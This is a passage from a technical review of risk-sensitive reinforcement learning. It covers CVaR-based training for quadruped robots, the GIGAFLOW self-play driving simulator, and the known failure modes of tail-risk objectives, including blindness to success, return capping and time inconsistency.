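Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a separate policy for each level of caution on the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. They maximised the mean return, subject to a constraint that the CVaR of the return stay above a threshold. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the constraint by lowering the score of every run whose return D falls below η, an estimate of the boundary of the worst fraction q. The run then scores

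D − (λ/q)(η − D).

With λ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, a run whose return is 10 below the boundary loses another 20. Good runs keep their full return, so the policy still learns from successes. Zeng and Dixit found that two methods that maximise CVaR directly, one of which caps high returns, learned less in the same training time.

The constraint's threshold follows a moving average of the policy's own VaR, rather than a limit on failure that somebody chose. A policy's VaR is never lower than its CVaR, so once returns level off, the policy cannot meet the constraint unless its worst outcomes are all equally bad. λ should therefore keep rising until it reaches a preset cap, after which training in effect maximises the mean return plus a fixed multiple of CVaR.

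Zeng and Dixit trained policies at q = 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and one with PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises the mean. All of them learned on flat simulated ground. They then tested the policies in eight altered simulations:

- With drifting noise in the speed readings, delayed joint commands, rough ground or random pushes, smaller values of q gave a higher mean return and a higher CVaR.
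- With random floor friction or outdated sensor readings, q = 0.25 did best.
- With altered joint stiffness or a 20-degree slope, PPO did best.

According to the paper's abstract, its method achieves nearly twice the mean and tail performance of other methods in unseen environments. That figure applies to q = 0.05 in two of the eight tests, those with drifting noise and delayed commands.

The real-robot experiment compared three policies on flat ground, on a ramp and on artificial grass with 11 cm soft cones hidden under it. Success on the grass meant staying upright for 80 seconds while following commands.

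| Test | Measure | q = 0.05 | q = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat | Reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | Success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp | Reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass | Success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass | Reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

(The paper reports 15 trials for each entry, but most of these percentages would need 20.)

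Moderate caution improved the robot's walking on the ramp. The policy trained at q = 0.25 developed a stable trot. The PPO policy was faster but lost its balance on unexpected contact. The most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb in 30% of its trials, which accounted for two thirds of its failures. On the grass, it stayed upright most often, but when Zeng and Dixit commanded full speed, it stopped advancing once a foot caught in a hidden cone. The policy trained at q = 0.25 stepped over the cones.

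### Why tail training can help outside the simulator

A simulator always gets some probabilities wrong. Training on CVaR allows for this because, as Chow and colleagues proved, CVaR equals the mean return under the worst errors that multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/q. This limit applies to the combined effect of the errors over a whole run. Suppose a robot takes three steps and falls only if it slips on all three, and each slip is twice as likely on the real floor as in the simulator. The fall is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely, so q must be 1/8 or less to allow for it. Allowing for doubled slip probabilities at every step of a long walk would require a far smaller q. Chow and colleagues see the limit on the whole run as an advantage because it stops the policy from preparing for the worst at every moment.

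The multiplication also means that an event absent from the simulator keeps a probability of zero, whatever q is. If no simulated floor has a hidden cone, no error within the limit can add one. Designers no longer need to write a rule for each hazard, but to protect against cones, loose rugs or a dog that runs between the robot's legs, they still have to think of these hazards and include them in the simulator at least occasionally.

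Tail training helped the Go2 on the grass, but the theorem does not cover those tests because the simulator had no ramps, grass or cones. Zeng and Dixit cite a related result, that a change in physics lowers a policy's performance less if the policy does well even in its worst state, and they use CVaR as a stand-in for worst-state performance. A plausible explanation is that sensor noise and varying joint stiffness sometimes put the simulated robot off balance, and a policy that learned to recover from this can also recover from stumbling on a cone. Tail training would not help in this way with a hazard whose effects never occurred in training, such as a foot stuck in a drain.

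Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example from simulation in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*. They trained a four-legged Aliengo robot at q = 0.5, varying its body mass from half a kilogram below normal to one kilogram above, and then added an arm weighing about 4.5 kg. On flat ground with the arm held still, the robot stayed up for 99% of the test time on average, compared with 19% for standard training. With the arm moving, the figures were 52% and 30%. The robot also landed safely from a 40 cm platform on 93% of attempts, compared with 14% for standard training, but from 45 cm it did so on only 31%. The paper provides videos of tests on the real robot but no success rates.

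The cause of these gains is less clear. Shi and colleagues added penalties for dangerous states, such as 100 for a roll angle above one radian, but applied them with a probability of only one in 10,000 per step. They reasoned that such rare penalties would barely affect the mean but would strongly affect the worst outcomes. But at q = 0.5, CVaR can at most double any probability, so a penalty that averages 0.01 per step can average at most 0.02 under CVaR, which is still very small. The gains may instead come from CVaR's effect on ordinary falls and stumbles, and the comparison with standard training doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, the roll, pitch and torque thresholds are hand-written safety judgements, in the reward instead of in a rule.

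### Who chooses the setting

Schneider and colleagues leave the robot's level of caution to an operator or a route planner, and suggest that a beginner could steer the robot safely at its cautious setting. Other designers have tried to automate the choice.

Shi and colleagues switch to their cautious policy when the critic's predicted returns are widely spread, measured by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. On a simulated track with platforms and obstacles, switching achieved higher returns than any single policy. They chose this gap because outliers hardly affect it, but that also means it can miss a rare disaster. If the critic predicts an 80% chance of a return of 100 and a 20% chance of a crash with a return of 0, both percentiles are 100 and the gap is zero. The robot would then keep its ordinary policy despite the predicted risk of a crash.

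Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, object that most training keeps the caution setting fixed for a whole run, so the policy gets no training in changing it partway through, as it must in use. They also doubt that a robot's sensors can always show how dangerous a place is. During training, their method varies the weights on the predicted returns from one decision to the next. In use, it scores each action under the least favourable weights in a permitted set, so the robot's caution is adjusted by choosing that set. If the set consisted of all weightings that multiply each probability by at most 1/q, the score would again be CVaR.

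Zeng and Dixit let the robot find out by trial. They use a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and here the options are the trained policies. After each short episode, it calculates for every policy

average return + √(2s² ln(3/δ)/n) + 3R ln(3/δ)/n,

where n is the number of episodes with that policy, s² is the variance of its returns, R is the range of possible returns and δ is a small number that shrinks over time. The two added terms are large for a policy with few episodes, so the algorithm tries each one before it settles on the best. On flat ground it settled on PPO, and on the ramp on q = 0.25, in both cases within about two minutes.

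On the grass, the bandit stopped selecting q = 0.05, the policy that stayed upright most often, because that policy earned the least reward per second. By the end, it selected q = 0.25 on 53% of episodes and PPO on 47%. At the success rates in the table, this mix lowers the robot's chance of staying up for 80 seconds from 85% to about 58%. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit uses the training reward and does not account for the risk of the trial itself.

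Counting falls instead of reward would fix the ranking but take much longer. Telling an 85% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence takes around 45 trials of each policy, or about two hours of walking, and the robot would fall about 25 times.

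## Driving learned by self-play with collision penalties

A crash in a simulator uses only computing time, so a policy can crash as often as it needs to while learning. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained one driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic. They used modest collision penalties and maximised the mean return, with no extra weight on the worst outcomes. In a test among cautious copies of itself, the policy averaged about 3 million km between incidents. If that figure carried over to real roads, designers would have little need for a tail-risk objective.

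### One policy in every vehicle

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, as the programs that mastered chess and Go did. GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The same network controls all of them, whether they are the size of a pedestrian or a lorry. Each road user starts at a random place on a map of an artificial town and has to reach a random destination, passing through up to three waypoints.

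Every 0.3 seconds, the policy receives the local road layout, the traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 nearby road users. It can't observe their destinations or how careful they are. It then chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.

Each copy gets its own random size, top speed, steering response and reward weights. The policy takes these as inputs, much as the walking robots took a caution setting, so one network learns to drive both cautiously and recklessly.

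The surrounding traffic improves along with the policy. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a motorway. After 100 million steps of training (one step is one decision by one driver), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them merged without incident, although nobody had programmed a merging procedure.

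The full run simulated a trillion steps, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days. At the paper's price of under 5 dollars per million km, it cost less than 8,000 dollars. GIGAFLOW would need about two hours to simulate the 700,000 hours of merging in the earlier example of Mobileye's variance argument.

### The crashes this reward would accept

The reward is the sum of the terms below. Where the table gives a range, each driver draws its own weight from it at the start of a run.

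| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision at own speed v (in m/s) | −(0 to 3) − 0.1v |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Exceeding a comfort limit on acceleration or jerk | −(0 to 0.1) per step, for each limit |
| Driving against the traffic at 10 m/s | −(0.00025 to 0.275) per second |
| Driving 1 m off the preferred line | up to about −0.007 per second |
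| Reversing | −(0.00025 to 0.0075) per second |
| Moving forward faster than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second |
| Any time not spent stationary | −0.000025 per second |

This reward is very lenient by the parked-car test. The strictest driver loses 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 for a crash at 10 m/s. Suppose its trip has four goals, including the destination, and a crash ends the trip after two of them. If we ignore discounting and the small terms, a finished trip returns 4, the crash returns 2 − 4 = −2, and staying parked returns 0. The tolerance is 4/(4 + 2), so driving scores better than parking unless more than two-thirds of trips end in a crash. With a single goal, the tolerance is 20%.

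The reward also favors saving time. With γ = 0.999 per step, a one-second delay lowers the value of future rewards by about 0.33%. A driver with four goals ahead would lose 0.013 from that delay, but 8 from a crash that ended the trip (the penalty of 4 plus the four goals). Even the strictest driver therefore gains by saving one second if the risk of a crash from doing so is below about one in 600.

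A driver that often took such risks would not get near 3 million km without an incident. The likely explanation is that the choice seldom comes up, because in traffic where drivers can observe all their neighbours, the careful manoeuvre is usually about as fast as the risky one. Sisask et al. found some evidence for this with smaller policies trained in a similar way. Their drivers hit the edge of the road more often when the penalty was very low, but raising it beyond a quarter of the maximum made no further difference. They suggest that a driver has little to gain by hitting the edge.

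### A steady supply of bad drivers

GIGAFLOW keeps bad drivers on the road, which eases the shortage of crashes that Mobileye described. Some of these drivers are reckless because they drew a low collision penalty. In the data from Sisask et al., pairs of drivers whose collision weights were both in the lowest tenth made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions, and about half of all collisions involved at least one driver from that tenth. A careful driver in this traffic keeps meeting dangers that would not arise if every driver were careful.

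Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also interfere with some drivers directly. Up to 5% of them occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at random moments. The drivers around them get no warning. The algorithm excludes these erratic drivers' experience from the training data, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to drive like them.

Most of the remaining data is still uneventful driving, and the algorithm discards most of it. It estimates the advantage of each step and drops the step if the advantage's absolute value is below 1% of the recent maximum. If the largest is a crash at −4, the threshold is 0.04, so the algorithm drops a step on a clear road with an advantage of −0.01 and keeps a well-timed merge with +0.5. This filter removes about 80% of steps and more than doubles the training speed. In a shorter comparison, the policy trained without it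 also ended up worse, failing to reach as many as 5% of its goals in time.

It is less certain that the other drivers need to be copies of the policy. *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play, in which the policy also controls up to ten other vehicles, with training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic. Self-play had no consistent advantage across six evaluations. The self-play version trained with three disturbances, including sudden braking by the car in front, averaged 92.3, and the version without them averaged 93.1. But an average score is a poor measure of rare crashes, which are the reason for adding such disturbances.

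Filtering by advantage resembles tail-risk training, but it keeps surprising successes as well as failures, and the policy still maximises the mean return. CVaR would probably have added little by the end of training. The test runs behind the 3-million-km figure lasted ten minutes each, so a driver would have an incident in about one run in 920,000. At q = 0.05, the worst twentieth of those runs would be 46,000 runs, only one of which included an incident. Nearly all the others would have scored badly for some other reason, such as a traffic jam.

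CVaR might have helped earlier, while crashes were common, but nobody seems to have tried it in self-play on this scale. In other driving research, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* selects actions by CVaR. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) chooses between candidate paths using a score that combines the mean predicted outcome, the CVaR, and how much the prediction varies between possible futures.

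### Benchmarks, and who caused the collisions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without human driving data or further training. The CARLA score is the average over three sets of routes.

| Benchmark | Other traffic | Best earlier score | GIGAFLOW policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rule-based cars and scripted hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Rule-based cars, recorded pedestrians | 92.2 | 93.8 |
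| Waymax | Rule-based cars on recorded human paths | at most 94.3 | 99.2 |

The policy had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so only the other two benchmarks tested it on unfamiliar roads. The researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, combining progress, collisions and off-road driving.

The developers also watched every collision on the two benchmarks built from real traffic. Of the 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, they judged nine unavoidable, for instance because another road user appeared inside the car. They blamed four on pedestrians who followed their recorded paths into the car, and two on drivers who ran red lights. Waymax had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. In 41.7% of them, the vehicles or people overlapped from the start, and in 55.6% the rule-based traffic was at fault, often for swerving into the car. The policy caused the remaining five and could have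 avoided them. The developers made these judgments themselves, though they released the videos.

Whether the policy could have avoided an infraction sometimes depends on how much caution people expect. A fifth of its infractions on CARLA involve pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road, and the paper argues that a policy could avoid these only by overfitting to the scenario. But a careful human driver might slow down near people on the pavement before anybody steps out.

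The five avoidable collisions occurred in 44,097 Waymax scenes of eight seconds each. That is 98 hours of driving, or one avoidable collision about every 20 hours.

### Three million kilometres among copies of itself

In GIGAFLOW's own simulator, the same policy drove for 17.5 years between incidents, or about 153,000 hours. An incident there was any collision, however slight and whoever caused it, or any departure from the road. That definition is stricter than "avoidable and at fault", yet the interval is nearly 8,000 times as long. Part of the difference comes from errors in Waymax's recordings, and five collisions are too few for a precise rate. But the long test was also much easier in several ways:

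- All 50 drivers in each world ran the same policy, with the collision and off-road penalties at their maximum.
- The random noise in the vehicles' movements was off, and the traffic lights kept to a regular schedule.
- The policy made 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training.
- Drivers perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which left a safety margin of 10 cm on each side.
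- Every road user was at least 2 m long and 1.5 m wide, so nobody was on foot.

The paper doesn't report which driver caused each incident, but both drivers in every collision are copies of the same policy, so the policy is responsible either way.

The paper prints two human crash rates from the United States next to its own figure, but the conditions are too different for a comparison. The national rate counts only crashes reported to the police, while the other rate, from ride-hail driving in San Francisco, also includes unreported minor crashes. Both describe people driving among strangers on real roads. GIGAFLOW's figure counts every touch, but its drivers are identical and cautious, have nearly perfect information, and average about 20 km/h. Counting every touch makes the policy look worse against the national rate, while the easier traffic makes it look better against both rates. Nobody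 has measured the size of these effects.

Achieving the long interval also took a lot of manual work. As crashes became rare, software bugs came to cause most of the remaining ones. For example, the simulator could count a car as off the road because of a gap of less than a millimetre between two pieces of the map. The team repeatedly watched videos of incidents, fixed the bugs and retrained the policy.

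### Rules that emerged and rules that stayed

GIGAFLOW's reward has no term for following distance, giving way, or slowing down near pedestrians. The policy nevertheless learned to merge in turn, change lanes when another car cuts in, and take another route when something blocks the road 150 metres ahead. A driver that didn't do these things would crash or arrive late, so the policy could learn them from the penalties and goals alone.

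The reward still included other rules, such as those on red lights, driving direction and lane position. The simulator also capped each driver's speed and acceleration. Waiting at a red light reduces the reward a driver can expect. With four goals ahead, a two-minute wait would reduce it by about 1.3, which is more than the largest penalty for crossing on red. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. They found that the policy still waited at longer red lights in the benchmarks.

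Sisask et al. looked more closely at which traffic rules emerge. They trained their policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using networks a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and far less experience. The policy they tested had 57 years of experience and scored between 17 and 29 on CARLA, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW.

| Rule | In the reward? | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | Not directly | Complied in 127 of 128 tests |
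| Avoid collisions at junctions | Yes | No collisions in 63 tests |
| Give way when leaving a side road | No | Gave way in 41% of tests; the car on the main road did so in 59% |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | No | Stopped in 39% of tests |
| Let a pedestrian who is already crossing go first | No | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, drove in front in 15% |

Hiding the line that marks who must give way changed the cars' behaviour in only one of the 63 junction tests. The two cars avoided each other without the rule because both ran the same policy and either could let the other pass. A human driver on the main road expects priority, so the same behaviour could cause a crash.

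The red-light penalty did not always produce the intended behaviour either. In the simulator, the line that cars must not cross on red covers only the lane that enters the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask et al. inspected, the policy avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the rest came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation. GIGAFLOW had very few red-light violations with a similar reward, and Sisask et al. could not explain why.

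### What the simulated traffic leaves out

Drivers in GIGAFLOW get the positions and speeds of their neighbours from the simulator. It adds some random noise but does not model road users hidden from view, such as a cyclist behind a van. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any on-board sensors can supply this kind of information. The policy coped with the imperfect recordings in nuPlan and Waymax, but a real car's perception can fail in ways those recordings don't contain.

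Several teams now use self-play to train policies that drive from images. Pictura draws simple outlines of the scene as a camera would see them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains on rendered views, but with a form of imitation learning that needs less experience than reinforcement learning. *TerraTransfer* (2026) first trains a policy by self-play without images, then uses it to teach a second policy that drives from images. Its simulator includes pedestrians, but they do not learn.

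GIGAFLOW's pedestrians learn, but they hardly resemble people. According to the published settings, a pedestrian-sized agent moves by the same equations as a car and has a random top speed between 13 and 30 m/s, so even the slowest can exceed 45 km/h. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for its artificial maps and uniform dynamics. The criticism of the dynamics is only partly fair, because GIGAFLOW's drivers vary in size, speed and response to the controls.

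The paper calls its policy surprisingly human-like because the policy scored 0.62 on a test of how well simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. Recorded human driving scores 0.72 and traffic that never moves scores 0.50, so 0.62 is less impressive than it sounds. The match was especially poor for speed.

*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people, and it uses a model of human driving to limit the divergence. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small amount of human driving data to the training.

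Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and make no claim about real roads. Sisask et al. want to put their policy in a real car in Tartu, but they write that it still collides and leaves the road too often. They propose larger networks, longer training and extra penalties for specific behaviour, such as driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. They have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has given way at a stop line, so they may have to teach that rule from human examples.

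## Three ways training on rare losses has failed

The GIGAFLOW policy maximised the mean return, and its simulator could supply as many crashes as training needed. Training on the worst outcomes is harder, even with that supply. In published experiments, some policies never learned from their own successes, and others returned to dangers they had once avoided. A tail-risk objective can also favour one action for a later step at the start of a run and a different one when that step arrives.

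### Successes that the algorithm discards

The standard policy gradient for CVaR works on a batch of N runs. The algorithm ranks them by return, finds the boundary of the worst fraction q, and discards every run above it. Each remaining run then changes the policy in proportion to

(return − boundary) / (qN).

With 400 runs and q = 0.05, the algorithm keeps only the 20 runs with the lowest returns. A run whose return is 10 below the boundary gets a weight of −10/20 = −0.5, so the algorithm makes its actions less likely. No run gets a positive weight, so the policy learns which actions to avoid but never learns directly from a run that went well.

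Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. It does the most damage when many runs fail in the same way. Suppose 100 of the 400 runs fail with a return of −32 and none returns less. The worst 20 runs then all return −32, so the boundary is also −32 and every weight is zero. The policy doesn't change, and the next batch looks much the same. The algorithm stalls here because the failure probability exceeds q.

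Training can restart only if a batch happens to contain 20 failures or fewer instead of about 100. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of this happening within n batches is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − q)²),

where β is the share of runs that fail identically. In the example, the chance is less than one in 70 million over a million batches. Larger batches make it smaller still, because the share of failures in a large batch stays closer to 25%. The theorem needs exactly equal returns. If the failures differed slightly, training would continue, but it would concentrate on those slight differences and still discard the successes.

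Their demonstration is a simulated maze with a short and a long route to a target worth 16 points. Each of the first 32 steps subtracts a point. The short route crosses a zone where, on 20% of runs, a guard takes an average of 32 points. That averages 6.4 points per run, less than the long route loses in extra steps, so the short route has the higher mean return. But on the worst 5% of short-route runs, the guard takes about 76 points on average, which leaves a return below −60. Wandering without reaching the target or the guard returns −32, and the long route does much better than either.

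At q = 0.05, the algorithm correctly learned to stop taking the short route. As it did, the policy began to take the long route on up to half of the runs in a batch. None of those runs was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm discarded them all and never learned the long route.

### Gradual caution and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. One starts q at 1 and lowers it steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. With a target of 0.05, the algorithm still uses about half of the runs when training is 40% complete, so it learns from many successes. With this schedule alone, the policy learned to take the short route, which has the best mean, and kept taking it as q fell.

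The other remedy is to oversample difficult conditions. After each batch, the algorithm checks how often the guard was present in the worst runs and how much he charged, and makes those conditions more common in the next batch. It then weights the runs to correct for the oversampling. If the guard appears on 80% of runs instead of 20%, a run with him counts 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 as much, and a run without him counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as much. A fifth of each batch keeps the original mix of conditions, in case different conditions become dangerous as the policy changes. Oversampling alone also failed, because the algorithm still discarded the successes.

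With both remedies, the policy learned the long route. Greenberg and colleagues say the schedule exposes the algorithm to successful routes, while the oversampling tests those routes under bad conditions. That explanation is incomplete, because exact weights would cancel oversampling's effect on the average, leaving only a less noisy estimate. The researchers kept the weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which may have preserved some of the extra caution.

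They also trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds, with q = 0.01. That driver makes 20 decisions per run and brakes hard on 0.2% of them, so about 4% of runs include an emergency stop. The standard CVaR method keeps only four runs from a batch of 400, and it produced a policy with a worse CVaR than one trained on the mean. The combined method lowered the average loss in the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with these alternatives. Its policy kept a longer distance from the driver in front, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the policy trained on the mean had.

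Oversampling works only for conditions that designers have thought to include and can control, such as hard braking, one of the leading driver's five possible actions. Blindness to success also extends beyond policy gradients. Greenberg and colleagues report similar limitations in methods that use distributional critics.

### Capping the good returns

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but limits how much a good one counts. It replaces each return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap, and maximises the ordinary mean. A success still scores higher than a failure, so the policy can learn from it, but an exceptional success cannot compensate for a disaster.

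They prove that this gives the same best policy as maximising CVaR if C equals that policy's VaR. The worst fraction q of runs contributes at most q × CVaR to the capped mean, and the other runs contribute at most (1 − q) × C. The policy with the highest CVaR reaches both limits, so no other policy can score higher.

But the cap has to be accurate. At q = 0.02, the delivery robot's best route is the slow one, which always returns 80, so the correct cap is 80. The slow route then scores 80 and the fast one scores 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. With a cap of 81, the slow route still scores 80, but the fast one scores 80.2.

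Nobody knows the best policy's VaR before training, so the algorithm moves the cap towards the VaR of the current policy. Training can then get stuck on a worse policy. If the delivery robot starts on the fast route, its VaR at q = 0.02 is 100, because only 1% of runs crash. The cap rises to 100, where the fast route scores 99 and the slow route scores 80, so the robot never changes route. If the cap starts at 50, the slow route scores 50 and the fast one 49.5. The robot then takes the slow route, and the cap rises to 80 and stays there.

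Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In two versions of the guarded maze, a low minimum worked better than the theoretically correct cap, which was higher. With the higher cap, the policy learned the short route first and never found the long one. The low cap made the length of the route hardly matter at first, so the policy could explore.

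They had also made the maze harder by charging for every step, which makes doing nothing worse than the short route. They trained each method six times on the version with continuous positions:

| Method | Learned the long route | Learned the short route | Did not learn to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst runs only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
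| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If return capping and the PPO version were equally reliable, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six capped runs were among the eight that succeeded. In a simpler version of the maze, the PPO version also learned the long route every time, but it needed about twice as many steps.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. In a road-navigation task, the PPO version performed about as well as return capping, except that two of its eight runs never learned to reach the destination. In a simulated Moon landing, where the right-hand side offered a larger but very variable reward, a minimum cap taken from a do-nothing policy did not work consistently, so Mead and colleagues first had to train an ordinary policy for an extra 400,000 steps to find a better minimum. Capping is a promising way to avoid discarding successes, but the evidence that it suits complicated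 robots is weak, and a capping method did worse than Zeng and Dixit's own method on the Go2.

### Estimating disasters from milder losses

Return capping makes better use of successful runs but does not produce more disasters, so at q = 0.001 a batch of 20,000 runs still has only 20 in the tail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) estimates that tail from a larger number of moderately bad runs. It uses extreme-value theory, which shows that, for many distributions, losses above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a scale σ and a shape ξ. A larger ξ means extreme losses are more common.

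Let u be the threshold and s the share of runs above it divided by q. The average loss in the worst fraction q is then

u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

or u + σ(1 + ln s) when ξ = 0. Suppose 5% of runs lose more than 10, and those runs exceed 10 by an average of 2. At q = 0.001, s is 50. If ξ = 0, the worst thousandth of runs loses 19.8 on average. If ξ = 0.4, with the same average excess, it loses 30.9. The algorithm estimates σ and ξ from all 1,000 runs above the threshold, so it has fifty times as many to learn from. When a statistical test rejects the fit, it goes back to averaging the worst runs directly.

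Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested this on a financial problem. A neural network had to hedge an option, which means trading the underlying share to offset what the option's seller might owe. The simulated share price occasionally jumped by around half. They trained one policy on the extrapolated CVaR and another on the directly measured one, both at q = 0.001:

| Test | Measure | Direct CVaR | Extrapolated CVaR |
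|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths | Mean loss | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary paths | 95th percentile of loss | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| 3,000 extreme paths | Mean loss | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme paths | 95th percentile of loss | 49.22 | 35.46 |

The extreme paths all came from the 0.1% of market outcomes with the highest option payoffs. Extrapolation clearly helped on those paths, whether training used 50,000 paths or 400,000. But in a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods ended with similar validation CVaR, the measure both were meant to reduce. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the improvement on extreme paths does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

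Extrapolation may work less well for robots than for share prices. A larger price jump causes a proportionately larger loss, whereas a near miss may cause almost no loss and a slightly closer approach may cause a crash. A curve fitted to near misses does not predict that sudden increase. The method seems better suited to damage that grows smoothly, such as the force of a foot hitting the ground. Mobileye's doubts about learning from near misses apply here too.

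### A preference that reverses midway

The remaining problem with CVaR would exist even with unlimited data. Suppose half of a robot's runs return 0 whatever it does. In the other half, it reaches a choice between a certain return of 60 and a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.8 and 20 otherwise. The designer has set q = 0.6.

Measured from the start, the worst 60% of runs are the 50% that return 0 and the next-worst 10%. If the robot takes the certain option, that 10% returns 60, and CVaR is (0.1 × 60)/0.6 = 10. If it gambles, 10% of all runs return 20, and CVaR is (0.1 × 20)/0.6 = 3.3, so the certain option is better.

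If the robot applies q = 0.6 again when it reaches the choice, the worst 60% of gambles consists of the 20% that return 20 and another 40% that return 100, so CVaR is (0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 100)/0.6 = 73.3. This is more than 60, so the robot gambles, even though the best plan at the start was not to. The decision changes because the runs that returned 0 filled most of the tail at the start, so only the worst fifth of the gambles counted, while the worst three fifths count at the choice.

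This is the time inconsistency that Majumdar and Pavone described. Static risk applies the measure once, to the return of the whole run as seen from the start, while dynamic risk applies it at every step, working backwards. In the example, the gamble is worth 73.3 when the choice is made, so its value at the start is (0.1 × 73.3)/0.6 = 12.2. Taking the certain 60 would give 10, so gambling has the higher value at both moments under the dynamic measure.

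The dynamic value can be too optimistic. It is 12.2 for gambling, but the worst 60% of gambling runs average 3.3. It can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of slipping at each of two steps. It falls and earns 0 if it slips at both, and earns 100 otherwise. It falls on 1% of runs, so its static CVaR at q = 0.1 is 90. The dynamic calculation assumes the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, so it assumes two slips and gives 0. Mead and colleagues cite Lim and Malik for the general finding that dynamic CVaR can produce behaviour that is too cautious or too optimistic.

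### What common algorithms optimise

At every step, RACER and many similar methods favour the action whose predicted return has the highest CVaR at a fixed q. Lim and Malik showed that this may optimise neither static nor dynamic CVaR.

A small addition to the example shows how. Suppose the robot can decline the whole task at the start for a certain return of 5. The critic predicts, correctly, that the robot will gamble if it reaches the choice. Seen from the start, gambling has a CVaR of 3.3, so the robot declines:

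| Method | Decision at the start | Decision at the choice | Value calculated at the start | True CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | accept | certain 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Dynamic CVaR | accept | gamble | 12.2 | 3.3 |
| Fixed q at every step | decline | would gamble | 5 | 5 |

Because of this mismatch, a designer who sets q = 0.1 in such a system cannot assume that it maximises the average of the worst tenth of runs. Such methods can still be useful, as RACER's results show.

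To follow the static plan, the robot has to change its tail fraction as a run unfolds. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) does this indirectly by training the policy against an adversary, a second network that changes the probabilities of what happens next. The adversary's budget starts at 1/q. After each event, the algorithm divides the budget by the factor by which the adversary changed that event's probability.

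In the example without the option to decline, the budget starts at 1/0.6 = 1.67. The adversary uses it to raise the probability of the runs that return 0 from 50% to 83%. That lowers the probability of reaching the choice to 17%, a third of its original value. If the robot reaches the choice anyway, the budget becomes 1.67/(1/3) = 5, enough to raise the probability of the gamble's bad outcome from 20% to 100%. The certain 60 is therefore better at the choice, as it was at the start. A budget of 5 corresponds to q = 0.2, down from 0.6, so the robot has to become more cautious after the good luck of reaching the choice.

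Godbout and colleagues prove that the policy at the equilibrium of this game maximises static CVaR if the networks are flexible enough to represent it. The proof assumes that the adversary can read and change the simulator's transition probabilities, which is impossible on a real road. They also consider only policies that don't depend on the history of a run, and acknowledge that the best policy for CVaR may depend on it.

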